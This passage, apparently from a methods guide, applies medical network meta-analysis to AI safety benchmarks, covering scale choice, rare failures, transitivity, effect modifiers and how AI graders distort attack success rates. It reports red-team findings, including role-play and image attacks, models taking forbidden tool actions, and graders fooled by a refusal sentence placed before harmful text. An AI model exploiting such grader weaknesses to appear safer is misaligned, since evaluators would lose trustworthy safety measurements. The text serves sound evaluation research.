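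Rounding is easier to check. A published 0.98 could be anything from 0.975 to 0.985, a range of 0.52 in log odds, whereas the same rounding at 0.65 covers only 0.04. If every score were rounded in the least favourable way, the first estimate through Gemini could lie anywhere from −0.48 to −0.09, and the one through Grok anywhere from −0.04 to 0.33. The direct differences could lie from 1.15 to 1.81 on HarmBench and from 0.26 to 0.52 on AIR-Bench. Rounding could therefore change the sign of the Grok estimate, but it cannot explain the disagreement between the Gemini estimate and either direct result.

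### Which scale to subtract on

Perhaps the differences would have added up better on a scale other than log odds. Van Valkenhoef and Ades stressed the need for additivity by titling their reply to a paper on rank reversals *Evidence Synthesis Assumes Additivity on the Scale of Measurement*. The main alternatives to log odds are the risk difference, which subtracts percentages, and the risk ratio, which divides them.

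Risk differences produce an impossible score here, as they did in the invented example. Adding Claude's 27-point lead over Gemini on HarmBench to Gemini's AIR-Bench score of 0.74 gives Claude a predicted score of 1.01 out of 1.

An indirect comparison using risk ratios can also favour a different treatment depending on whether it counts the patients who got worse or those who did not. *Indirect comparison* (2009) demonstrates this with two drugs for multiple sclerosis. The indirect risk ratio made natalizumab 30% more effective than interferon when calculated from the patients who got worse, but 16% less effective when calculated from those who did not. The odds ratios were 0.83 for getting worse and 1.21 for not getting worse. These are reciprocals, so both favour natalizumab.

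The same thing happens with the safety scores if DeepSeek R1 is the comparator and the scores are read as rates. With Claude's AIR-Bench score and GPT-5's HarmBench score hidden, the ratio of GPT-5's unsafe responses to Claude's is 0.89, so GPT-5 would be unsafe less often. The ratio for safe responses is 0.99, so GPT-5 would also be safe less often. A developer could choose whichever version looked better. Using log odds, also called the logit, avoids this. The NICE Decision Support Unit's *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 2* (2014), a guide for health economists in Britain, describes the logit as appropriate for probability outcomes.

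In the November 2025 example, though, no scale would have worked. If test difficulty adds the same amount to every model's score, then switching tests must move every score in the same direction. Between HarmBench and AIR-Bench, Gemini rose from 0.65 to 0.74 and GPT-5 fell from 0.98 to 0.93, and both changes are too large to attribute to chance. Stretching or squeezing the scale cannot turn a fall into a rise. An analyst can check for such opposite changes in a minute, before calculating anything, using any two tests that share several models.

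### Perfect scores and rare failures

Log odds become unstable near 0 and 1. On a test of 400 prompts, one more unsafe response lowers a model's log odds by 0.12 if it scored 0.98, but by only 0.01 if it scored 0.65. A model with no unsafe responses has infinite log odds. Stanford AIMS ran into this problem when it fitted a statistical model to the HarmBench results of 81 AI models on 400 prompts. One AI model got the same mark on every prompt, so its estimate was unbounded and the chart shows it at the edge.

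The traditional remedy, the continuity correction, adds a small number, usually one half, to each count. Suppose one model has no failures in 100 prompts and another has three. Adding 0.5 to every count gives a gap of 1.98 in log odds, and adding 0.1 gives 3.46. These results differ only because the analyst chose a different constant. Balduzzi and colleagues caution that such corrections can make the statistical model perform badly.

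Their package offers two methods designed for rare events. One, the Mantel-Haenszel method, first discards every study in which nobody had an event. It then groups studies that compared the same set of treatments and drops any treatment with no events in its group. This is reasonable for drugs with rare side effects, but in a safety network it could remove the model with the best record. Both methods assume that the true difference is the same in every study.

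*Decision-ready evidence for vital pulp therapy*, a network meta-analysis of dental materials, analysed data with success rates close to 100% and no failures in some groups. Its main analysis used the binomial form of the network model, which accepts zeros without correction. This is usually the best starting point for AI results, but if an AI model never fails, the best-fitting effect is still infinite, and only a prior (in a Bayesian analysis) or a penalty keeps the estimate finite. The current documentation for *netmeta* lists penalised logistic regression as an option. When the data contain zeros, the analyst should rerun the fit with a different prior or penalty and report how much the result changes.

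If a model passes all n prompts in a test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to safety tests. The bound is 0.57% after no failures in 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, and 0.14% after no failures in 2,100.

Beyond that, the strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on how rare failures are. Kaur compares two hypotheses, a given failure rate and half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is strong evidence. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, and a model that fails once in a thousand prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520. Kaur calculates that for rates below about 14 in a million, even 100,000 clean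 prompts would not double the odds in favor of the lower rate. The failure rates are assumptions, and the mathematics is old, as Kaur acknowledges, but the calculation is easy to repeat with other numbers.

Comparing two models' failure rates is harder than putting an upper limit on one. Kaur estimates that a test with 400 prompts, the size of HarmBench, has a 19% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 0.5% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model. If two models have each passed a different test without a failure, an indirect comparison can't show which is safer. Both failure rates have an upper limit but no lower limit above zero, so the ratio between them could be anything. A results table should therefore give the two upper limits without ranking the models.

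The number of prompts can be a misleading measure of a test's size. Kaur points to Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which found a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. The result therefore gives a rate per prompt, with an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, but no rate per response. Prompts that share a template also provide less information than independent ones. If they come in families of 25 and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the test provides only as much information as 29% as many independent prompts would. Kaur counts a hundred attempts by an expert as one trial if the expert adapts each attempt to the last.

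When two models rarely fail, the choice of comparator greatly affects how many prompts an indirect comparison needs. Suppose again that the models fail 1% and 0.5% of the time. If the comparator also fails 1% of the time, each test needs about 6,100 prompts to match the precision of Kaur's 3,700-prompt direct test. If the comparator fails half the time, 3,800 are enough, because its log odds are then measured very precisely. An old, unsafe model is therefore the better comparator for precision, but it may respond to a change of test quite differently from the two safe models, and adding prompts would not correct for that.

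## Judging whether different scenario sets can be linked

The indirect comparison of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went wrong because Claude's lead over Gemini was larger on HarmBench than on AIR-Bench. Unlike in that exercise, analysts usually can't check the result against the right answer, so they have to judge in advance, from the contents of the two scenario sets, whether a gap between models on one set is likely to hold on the other.

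### What transitivity requires

This is the assumption of transitivity, which medical statisticians define in several ways. *Low awareness of the transitivity assumption in complex networks of interventions* (Spineli, Kalyvas and colleagues, 2024) lists five definitions and treats them as interchangeable.

The most practical requirement is that the linked studies should have a similar mix of effect modifiers. Chaimani and colleagues give the example of weight-loss trials in which 80% of patients are moderately obese and 20% severely obese, linked to trials with the opposite mix. If severity strongly affects how much better one adviser does than another, the indirect comparison is probably invalid.

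A second version requires the common comparator to be the same in both groups of studies. If patients saw the dietitian every week in one group of trials and every month in the other, "dietitian" means two different treatments. An AI model can also change without changing its name. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, questioned one model through its public interface and compared the graded answers with its answers from two months earlier. The grades differed on 33.6% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Ordinary variation between runs would have changed about 2% of the grades.

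In a third version, the question is whether one imaginary trial could have included every treatment. Chaimani and colleagues describe four chemotherapy regimens. Two suit only stage I cancer, one suits only stage II, and one suits both. The regimen that suits both stages connects the others in a network diagram, but no sensible trial could assign the same patients to all four. The AI equivalent would be linking a text-only model to a model tested on harmful images.

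The other two versions concern the missing results. The first is that the reasons a treatment is missing from a trial should be unrelated to how well it would have done. The second is that if the trials of A against B had included C, C's lead over A should have differed from its lead over A in other trials only by the ordinary variation between trials.

For AI models these versions are not really interchangeable. All six models in the HarmBench and AIR-Bench exercise took both tests, so a joint trial was clearly possible, yet the indirect comparison still failed. In medicine, eligibility is a useful clue because the stage of a cancer affects both which drugs a patient can take and how well they work. It is a poor clue for language models, since almost any of them can answer almost any text prompt. The joint-trial test can rule out a link between scenario sets, but passing it is weak evidence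 for one, and the effect modifiers matter much more.

Medical reviewers sometimes refuse to link sets of trials. *Comparative effectiveness of interventions to facilitate deprescription of benzodiazepines* decided against a network meta-analysis partly because community trials had tested light interventions, such as patient education, while specialised clinics had tested intensive ones, probably on different kinds of patients. But only about one in nine of the 721 network meta-analyses that Spineli and colleagues surveyed assessed transitivity by reasoning about the studies. Around half used statistical checks, most often a comparison of direct and indirect results, which is impossible for treatments that no trial has compared directly.

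### Whether indirect evidence is observational

Chaimani and colleagues, writing for Cochrane, classify indirect comparisons as "observational evidence across randomized trials", which may be confounded like any other observational evidence. Nobody randomly assigned the patients to trials, so the trials may differ in ways that affect the result.

Ades and colleagues reject this label. They argue that confounding in an observational study usually refers to prognostic factors, such as a patient's age, that affect how patients fare under any treatment. Randomisation balances these factors within each trial, and an indirect comparison uses only the differences within trials. They ask how one randomised trial can support a causal conclusion if two or three cannot.

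Ades and colleagues also argue that an indirect comparison needs no separate assumption of consistency. Ordinary meta-analysis already assumes exchangeability, which means that nothing known in advance about the studies would lead an analyst to expect a larger difference in one than in another. Within any one study, the true difference between B and C must equal the B-to-A difference minus the C-to-A difference, even if the study left out one of the three. If the true differences in all the studies, including unmeasured ones, come from the same distribution, their averages must obey the same rule, so consistency follows from exchangeability alone. Ades and colleagues compare exchangeable studies to a basket of green apples, which can vary in size by any amount as long as there are no oranges among them. *Multilevel network meta-regression for multistate models* (2026) also treats consistency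 as a consequence of exchangeability, and Tu, Farina and colleagues (2026) present this view alongside Cochrane's definition in *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis*.

Jansen and Naci (2013) argue in *Is network meta-analysis as valid as standard pairwise meta-analysis?* that prognostic factors and effect modifiers can both bias an observational study, but only effect modifiers can bias a network of randomised trials. They still call this bias confounding. In one of their examples, 30% of patients in every A-against-B trial have severe disease, compared with 70% in every A-against-C trial. The trials within each group agree perfectly, but the indirect comparison of B with C is biased.

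The dispute is largely about terminology, since both sides accept that an imbalance in effect modifiers ruins an indirect comparison. The exchangeability argument reduces several assumptions to one, but that one is no easier to verify. Ades and colleagues acknowledge that most networks contain too few studies to test it, so subject experts have to judge it beforehand. For AI results, Jansen and Naci's account is the most useful because it specifies what the analyst should look for.

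### Identical prompts in place of randomisation

The nearest medical equivalent to giving every model the same prompts is the within-person trial that Tu and colleagues describe, in which two teeth in the same mouth might receive different treatments. In such trials, the first treatment can affect the response to the second. AI evaluators can largely avoid this problem by clearing the conversation between prompts, as *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) did when it tested four models on 363 prompts.

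When two models in a study get identical prompts, a gap between their results can't come from one having had harder prompts. Other conditions may still differ, for example if only one model ran with an external filter. When an attacker adapts each attempt to the model's last answer, the models no longer get the same prompts, so one may have had harder prompts than the other.

Giving every model in a study the same prompts does not make that study's scenario set comparable to another study's. Different teams wrote the sets for different purposes, and prompts were not assigned to sets at random. Two evaluators could fix this by drawing both sets at random from one large pool of prompts. The sets would then differ only by chance, and transitivity would hold on average by design, provided the evaluators used the same settings. None of the system cards and leaderboards considered so far describes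 doing this.

### How a different mix of harms reverses a result

The invented attack success rates below (lower is safer) show what can happen without it. The first scenario set has 80 requests for help with cyberattacks and 20 for help with fraud, and the second has the opposite mix.

| Model | Cyberattack requests | Fraud requests | First set (80 cyber, 20 fraud) | Second set (20 cyber, 80 fraud) |
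|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 26% | 44% |
| B | 15% | 10% | 14% | not run |
| C | 20% | 15% | not run | 16% |

B is safer than C on both kinds of request. But suppose the evaluators published only the totals. On the first set, B's log odds of an unsafe response are 0.77 lower than A's. On the second, C's are 1.42 lower than A's. Subtracting puts B's log odds 0.65 above C's, so B's odds of an unsafe response appear to be almost twice as high as C's.

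The error comes from A's weakness on fraud, which makes A easy to beat on a set made up mostly of fraud requests. Of B and C, only C took that set. The raw totals of 14% and 16% put B and C in the right order only by chance.

With separate results for the two kinds of request, the analyst can compare B and C within each kind. B minus C is then −0.35 for cyberattacks and −0.46 for fraud, and both figures are correct. Giving the second set the same mix of requests as the first would also have worked. C would then have scored 19%, and the indirect difference would have been −0.37.

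### Which features change the gap between models

Jansen and Naci advise researchers to list the likely effect modifiers before looking at the results, because differences noticed afterwards can lead to false explanations. For AI safety, a reasonable list includes the type of harm, whether the request is direct or embedded in a longer text, the attack method, the language, the number of turns in the conversation, access to tools, and whether the prompts were public before the model's training. Each can plausibly change how often models fail, but only those that also change the gaps between models are effect modifiers.

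There is strong evidence that how models rank on safety depends on the type of harm. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) attacked three Claude models across ten categories of harm. Opus 4.8 was the least safe of the three on child safety and cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, 9.24% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with 1.17% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was the least safe on seven of the other eight categories, including criminal and economic harm. These models all come from one developer, so an analyst should expect at least as much variation between models from different developers.

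The language of the prompts can also reverse which of two models appears safer. Ford and colleagues had their 363 prompts professionally translated into Mexican Spanish, and nine native speakers of each language rated the responses. With text-only prompts, the attack success rate against Mistral's Pixtral Large was 55.4% in English and 33.3% in Spanish, while the rate against Alibaba's Qwen Omni was 30.5% in English and 36.4% in Spanish. More lenient Spanish-speaking raters could explain lower rates for both models, but not a fall for one and a rise for the other.

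These results allow another test of an indirect estimate against known direct differences. Suppose one study had tested Pixtral in English, another had tested Qwen in Spanish, and both had included Claude Sonnet 4.5. The indirect estimate of Pixtral minus Qwen is 0.84 in log odds. The direct difference is 1.04 in English and −0.14 in Spanish, so the estimate is roughly right for English but has the wrong sign for Spanish. Claude's own rate was similar in both languages (11.6% in English, 12.3% in Spanish), so comparing its rates would not have revealed that language mattered.

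The effect of an attack method also depends on the language. Role-play attacks lost much of their effect in Spanish, while image-based attacks became somewhat more effective. A table that lists features separately can miss this interaction. One result on the effect of an attack alone is mildly reassuring. When Kaiyom and colleagues ran a gibberish attack on HarmBench, the gap between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo narrowed only from 1.81 to 1.45 in log odds.

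Studies of tool use have had conflicting results. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models matching requests as ordinary chat and as tasks with tools, such as one for making wire transfers. In chat, Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests and Command R 7B refused 67%. With tools, Qwen took a forbidden action on 54% of harmful requests and Command R on only 11%. This reversal is partly misleading, because Command R looked safe mainly by seldom using the tools. It called a tool on 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

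*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) covers models that process images as well as text. With tools, the average rate of failed refusals rose from 40.7% to 47.7% for open-weight models and from 22.1% to 26.3% for proprietary ones. The increases in log odds were 0.28 and 0.23, so the gap between the two groups stayed nearly the same on that scale. That study counted failed refusals both with and without tools, whereas Gupta and colleagues counted refusals in chat and forbidden actions with tools. Their change of measure may have reordered the models more than the tools did. Either way, an analyst should not link a chat test to a test of actions.

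Public exposure could matter because some models may have trained on a test's prompts and others not. The best evidence comes from tests of ability. *CleanScore* (2026) used models deliberately trained on different amounts of test material, and found that models trained on more of it had a larger advantage on the public version of a test. The advantage reached 0.187 when the test set itself had leaked, and was close to zero for models trained only on the legitimate training questions. For safety, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studied ten filtering models and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts. Either leakage or harder prompts could explain the drop.

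The evidence is thinnest for the number of turns. Ford and colleagues cite work in which attacks spread over several turns exposed failures that single-turn tests missed. This shows that the number of turns affects difficulty, but not whether it changes the gap between models. An analyst should keep the feature on the list until someone has tested the same models with both single-turn and multi-turn attacks.

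### Tabulating the features by comparison

The analyst then fills in a table with one column for each comparison to be linked. The example below is for an indirect comparison of Grok 4 and Qwen Omni through Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both studies included.

| Feature | Grok 4 against Claude: HarmBench in HELM Safety | Qwen Omni against Claude: English text prompts from Ford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
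| Type of harm | Copyright 100, cybercrime 67, misinformation 65, illegal activities 63, chemical or biological 56, harassment 25, general 22 | Illegal activities 167, unethical behaviour 128, disinformation 68 |
| Form of request | 199 direct, 99 embedded in a longer text, 100 for copyrighted text | Written around an attack strategy |
| Attack method | None | Role play 127, persuasion 62, suppressing refusals 54, others 120 |
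| Language | English | English |
| Turns | One | One |
| Tools | None | None |
| Public exposure | Well-known benchmark since 2024 | Written for an earlier study by the same team |

The table clearly shows that an analyst should refuse this link, even though it has a good common comparator. Every prompt in the second column uses a trick to get past the model's safeguards, and none in the first column does. A quarter of the HarmBench prompts ask for copyrighted text, which is not a category in the other set.

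Spineli (2024), in *An empirical study on 209 networks of treatments*, proposes reducing such a table to one number. On a categorical feature, two studies score 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. On a numerical feature, they score the difference between their values divided by the range across the whole network. The dissimilarity of the two studies is their average score over the features. When a comparison has several studies, Spineli takes the root mean square of the dissimilarities over all pairs of studies from the two comparisons. In the example above, the studies differ on four of seven features, so the dissimilarity is 0.57.

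Spineli's thresholds for low dissimilarity in general medicine are 0.13 and, more leniently, 0.53. They come from the usual amount of variation between medical trials and have no particular meaning for AI. They also flagged nearly every medical network in the study. Because all features count equally, a trivial mismatch adds as much to the score as one that invalidates the comparison. The score is useful for finding the worst-matched studies in a large network, but the decision about whether to link scenario sets should rest on the individual rows.

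### What eight benchmarks have in common

Descriptions of scenario sets can mislead, so it helps to know which sets rank models similarly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks totaling 5,255 prompts. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. If safety were a single trait, one factor would explain most of the variation, and analysts could link almost any two benchmarks.

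One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which consists of harmless requests that look harmful and gives models higher scores for answering them. Models that refused more harmful requests thus tended to refuse more harmless ones too. Averaging all eight benchmarks therefore cancels out much of the information. The average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was only 0.10.

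AdvBench is a set of plainly harmful requests and looks much like HarmBench, but it unexpectedly ended up in the contextual-harm factor with Health-ORSC, a set of health questions. These were the only two benchmarks graded by searching the responses for fixed phrases, so the shared grading method may partly explain why they were grouped together.

The factor analysis used the 134 models with a valid grade on every prompt. Although that sample is large for AI research, it is small for factor analysis, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they cannot cleanly decide between two factors and three. Many of the models are also closely related, and the full set includes 36 from Alibaba's Qwen family. The finding that one factor is too few is much more secure, because a separate analysis of individual prompts also rejected a single dimension.

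### One benchmark with several dimensions

Even a single benchmark can combine different traits. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined the HarmBench results of 81 models in HELM Safety. They counted a response as a pass only if both AI graders gave it a perfect mark. After two of the 400 prompts dropped out, the average pass rate was 0.67. They could not study HELM Safety's three other sets of harmful requests in the same way because almost every model passed almost every prompt in those sets.

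Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and predicted them with statistical models that assumed different numbers of traits. They scored the predictions by log loss, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes heavily. The best one-trait model had a log loss of 0.322. A model with separate traits for direct requests, embedded requests and requests for copyrighted text had a log loss of 0.258, and did better than the one-trait model in all five random splits of the data. A model with seven traits, one for each type of harm, did almost the same (0.255).

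Copyright was the most clearly distinct trait. It correlated at 0.45 with direct requests and 0.60 with embedded ones, while direct and embedded requests correlated at 0.79 with each other. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training. With the copyright prompts removed, treating direct and embedded requests as two traits still improved the predictions, but only from 0.293 to 0.278.

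Stewart and colleagues also looked for prompts on which pass rates differed between developers. They matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models of the same estimated overall ability and compared how often the matched models passed each prompt. Pass rates differed on 13 of the 398 prompts. When they scored the three types of prompt separately and matched the models within each type, the number fell to one. With a second statistical test, the same change reduced the number from 17 to two.

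Even if one developer's models passed all 13 prompts and the other's failed them all, their HarmBench scores would differ by only 3.3 percentage points. But the two groups are small, so the test probably missed weaker differences. Another scenario set could also contain many more prompts of the same kind.

The fall to one prompt also offers limited reassurance, because Stewart and colleagues estimated ability within each type from the same prompts they were checking. A real difference between developers on, say, copyright could therefore have been counted as a difference in ability. They acknowledge this, and add that related models from one developer are not statistically independent and that the results may depend on the two AI graders and the strict pass mark. They also studied only one benchmark in one release. The finding that HarmBench needs more than one dimension is better supported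 than the explanation for the 13 prompts.

### Which links look defensible

The correlations can be turned into a rough estimate of how often an indirect comparison would put two models in the wrong order. Suppose B took the first test, C took the second, and A took both. The error in the indirect estimate is the change in C's ability between the tests minus the change in A's. If abilities on the two tests follow a joint normal distribution with equal spread and correlation r, and the three models are random picks from the pool, the chance of the wrong order on the first test is

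arccos[(1 + r)/√(8 − 4r)]/π

This allows for an unlimited number of prompts, so none of the error comes from sampling. A coin toss would be wrong half the time.

| Tests being linked | Correlation | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench | 0.89 | 15% |
| Direct and embedded requests within HarmBench | 0.79 | 20% |
| AdvBench and Health-ORSC | 0.58 | 27% |
| Direct and copyright requests within HarmBench | 0.45 | 30% |
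| Refusal strictness and truthfulness | 0.01 | 38% |
| HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard | about −0.7 | 47% |

The correlations are probably too high for a comparison of two leading models, because both research teams included weak models as well as strong ones, and a wide range of ability raises a correlation. Leading models are closer together, so a smaller shift between tests is enough to reverse their ranking.

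The safest link is between two studies that used the same scenario set with the same settings. The next safest is between sets of harmful requests that match on language, attack method, number of turns and tools. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) ran the same attacks on HarmBench and a similar set, JailbreakBench. For measures of how much computing an attack needs, the rank correlations between the two sets were above 0.98, which would put the chance of getting the order wrong near 6%. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are also a reasonable pair, preferably without HarmBench's copyright prompts. Anyone can remove those, because Stanford publishes the result for each prompt. If both evaluators report results by type of harm, the analyst should link results for the same type, such as fraud to fraud.

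This evidence does not justify linking refusal to over-refusal or truthfulness, chat to actions with tools, or one language to another. It also does not justify linking overall averages such as the HELM Safety score, which mix several of these traits. Even for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, the typical error in an indirect estimate is about 0.66 standard deviations of model ability, nearly half the typical gap between two models picked at random. A lead smaller than this error could easily come from the change of test.

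## Checking what different graders do to the comparison

Two studies that use the same scenarios and settings can still be hard to link if different graders decided which responses were unsafe. In most large safety tests, the grader is an AI model that misses some unsafe responses and flags some safe ones.

### How grader errors change the observed rate

A grader's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe responses that it flags. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it flags. If θ is a model's true unsafe rate, correct flags make up TPR × θ of all responses and false alarms make up FPR × (1 − θ). The rate an evaluator should expect to see is the sum:

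observed rate = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

"Unsafe" here means unsafe under the threat model's success criteria. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that few studies state those criteria, which makes it unclear what a grader's accuracy refers to.

In their example, two systems each comply with half of all harmful requests. The grader is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected attack success rates are 46% and 60%. From these figures, the grader must catch 76% of the first system's unsafe responses and wrongly flag 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference in errors. The false gap is 0.57 in log odds, about twice the true gap of 0.29 between B and C in the earlier invented example.

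False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose a model never complies and the grader wrongly flags 1% of its responses. If the errors are independent and the evaluator counts a prompt as broken when at least one of 50 attempts is flagged, the measured attack success rate will be about 40%.

### When the errors cancel

If the grader has the same two error rates for every model, subtracting one model's observed rate from another's gives

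observed B − observed A = (TPR − FPR) × (θ of B − θ of A)

Statisticians call TPR − FPR Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags at random. As long as J is above zero, the measured rates put the models in the right order, but each measured gap in percentage points is the true gap multiplied by J.

Log-odds gaps shrink too, by an amount that depends on the rates and on the kind of error. If two models have true unsafe rates of 1% and 5%, the true gap is 1.65. With a grader that misses 30% of unsafe responses but raises no false alarms, the measured rates would be 0.7% and 3.5%, and the gap would be 1.64. With a grader that misses nothing but flags 2% of safe responses, the measured rates would be 3.0% and 6.9%, and the gap would fall to 0.88. When failures are rare, false alarms therefore distort the comparison much more than misses, which lower both models' log-odds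 by nearly the same amount.

An indirect comparison goes wrong if its two gaps have shrunk by different amounts. In the invented example, the true rates were 20% for A and 10% for B on the easier test, and 50% for A and 25% for C on the harder one. The table shows the indirect estimate when each test uses either a perfect grader or one that catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones.

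| Grader on easier test | Grader on harder test | B minus C (log odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Perfect | 0.29 |
| Imperfect | Imperfect | 0.35 |
| Imperfect | Perfect | 0.85 |
| Perfect | Imperfect | −0.20 |

The estimate is only slightly off when the imperfect grader scores both tests. If the tests are scored by different graders, the estimate either triples or changes sign, even though neither grader is biased for or against any model.

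Shrinkage may also explain part of the failed comparison of GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Unlike a difference in difficulty, grader error could make GPT-5's safety score lower on AIR-Bench than on HarmBench while making Gemini 2.5 Pro's higher. Suppose the two tests were equally hard, HarmBench's scores were exactly right, and AIR-Bench's grader missed 37% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 6% of safe ones. HarmBench's unsafe rates of 2%, 8% and 35% for GPT-5, Claude and Gemini would then become 7%, 11% and 26% on AIR-Bench, all within a point of the actual results. But Grok 4's unsafe rate was 60% on both tests, and the same errors would have lowered it to 40% on AIR-Bench, so grader error can't be the whole explanation.

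Error rates that differ by model are a bigger problem, because they bias the comparison within a single study. Suppose the easier test has a perfect grader and the harder test has the imperfect one, but C's style of answering changes the imperfect grader's rates from 90% and 30% to 76% and 16% for C's responses. That difference alone moves the estimate from −0.20 to 0.39. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely. Both a rule-based grader and one built on GPT-4 often mistook it for compliance, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

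### How often safety graders agree with people

Several research teams that checked their AI graders against people in 2026 got reassuring results. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.84 for safe-or-unsafe verdicts in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which covers conversations with delusional or distressed users, three graders' agreement with people was 0.74 to 0.86 on a similar measure for safety, but only 0.17 to 0.57 for empathy. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared severity marks for 80 samples on a five-point scale. Its graders gave exactly the same mark as people about 85% of the time, and agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. These averages support using AI graders in general, but a grader could reach 0.8 overall and still be harsher on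 one developer's models.

Other results are much worse. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four graders on the same 596 responses from the HarmBench validation set. Three people had labelled each response. One grader was the classifier trained for HarmBench, and the others were small general-purpose models with a short grading instruction. The figures below are calculated from the precision and recall that Gao reports.

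| Grader | Unsafe responses caught | Safe responses wrongly flagged | Resulting attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% |

So an evaluator could have published any rate from 3% to 53% for the same responses. This is close to a worst case, because Gao did not tune the instruction and HELM Safety's two graders are far larger. Still, if a system card doesn't name its grader, readers can't tell which row applies.

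The HarmBench classifier did well in Gao's test but badly in a harder one. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) attacked four open-weight models with 100 HarmBench requests and collected human labels for 6,642 responses. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, four safety graders, including the HarmBench classifier, were only slightly more accurate than chance. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the response. For plain requests repeated many times, the classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

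These figures probably exaggerate the problem. To save labelling effort, Schwinn and colleagues kept only responses that another grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, and people found just 1,437 of them harmful. StrongREJECT had therefore wrongly flagged every harmless response in the sample, and the sample contains none of the responses it correctly passed as safe. The variation between models matters more for an indirect comparison, although the selection may have contributed to that too.

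How much graders agree depends heavily on the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), a study done on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, gave six graders the same GPT-4o-mini responses to requests adapted from AIR-Bench. On 56 responses about violence, crime and similar harms, chance-corrected agreement on safety was 0.60 in English. On 300 responses that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made automated decisions about people, it was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. Raw agreement on those 300 was 74%, but only because most graders rated nearly all of them safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that an AI model should not be giving it. A more accurate grader would not settle this disagreement, because it is about the success criterion.

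### Style, length and family preference

A grader that reacts to style can have different error rates for two models because they write differently. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 graders, all models from 2024 or earlier, which of two responses was safer. In one test, the responses were identical except that one opened with an apology. The right answer was always a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo favoured the response with the apology by a net 97 percentage points. Command R favoured the one without it by 49 points, and Command R Plus showed almost no preference. In a more realistic test with responses from two different models, adding an apology to all of one model's responses changed its win rate by up to 15 points.

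Gao found a similar weakness in pass/fail grading. Adding one sentence of refusal before unchanged harmful text reversed 39% to 88% of the general-purpose graders' correct verdicts, but only 0.4% of the HarmBench classifier's. A model that often apologises before complying would therefore look safer under some graders than under others.

The evidence on whether response length affects grading is mixed. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant made responses longer without changing their meaning, win rates moved by less than 2.5 points. But Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier finding that attack success rates vary with output length, and suspect grader error is the reason. Some of the effect may come from cutting responses short before grading. Gao's graders read only the first 512 tokens (word fragments) of each response, so they would have missed any harmful material after that.

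The evidence that graders favour models from their own family is less clear for safety than for general quality. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, cites several studies that found such a preference, but its own demonstration uses simulated data. In the Canadian study, GPT-4o-mini graded its own advice and gave every response the same safety verdict in all six languages. Graders from Meta, Google and Cohere were almost as uniform, so its uniform verdicts may have had nothing to do with authorship. To separate family preference from general leniency, evaluators need at least two graders from different families, each grading responses from both families, and preferably human labels as well.

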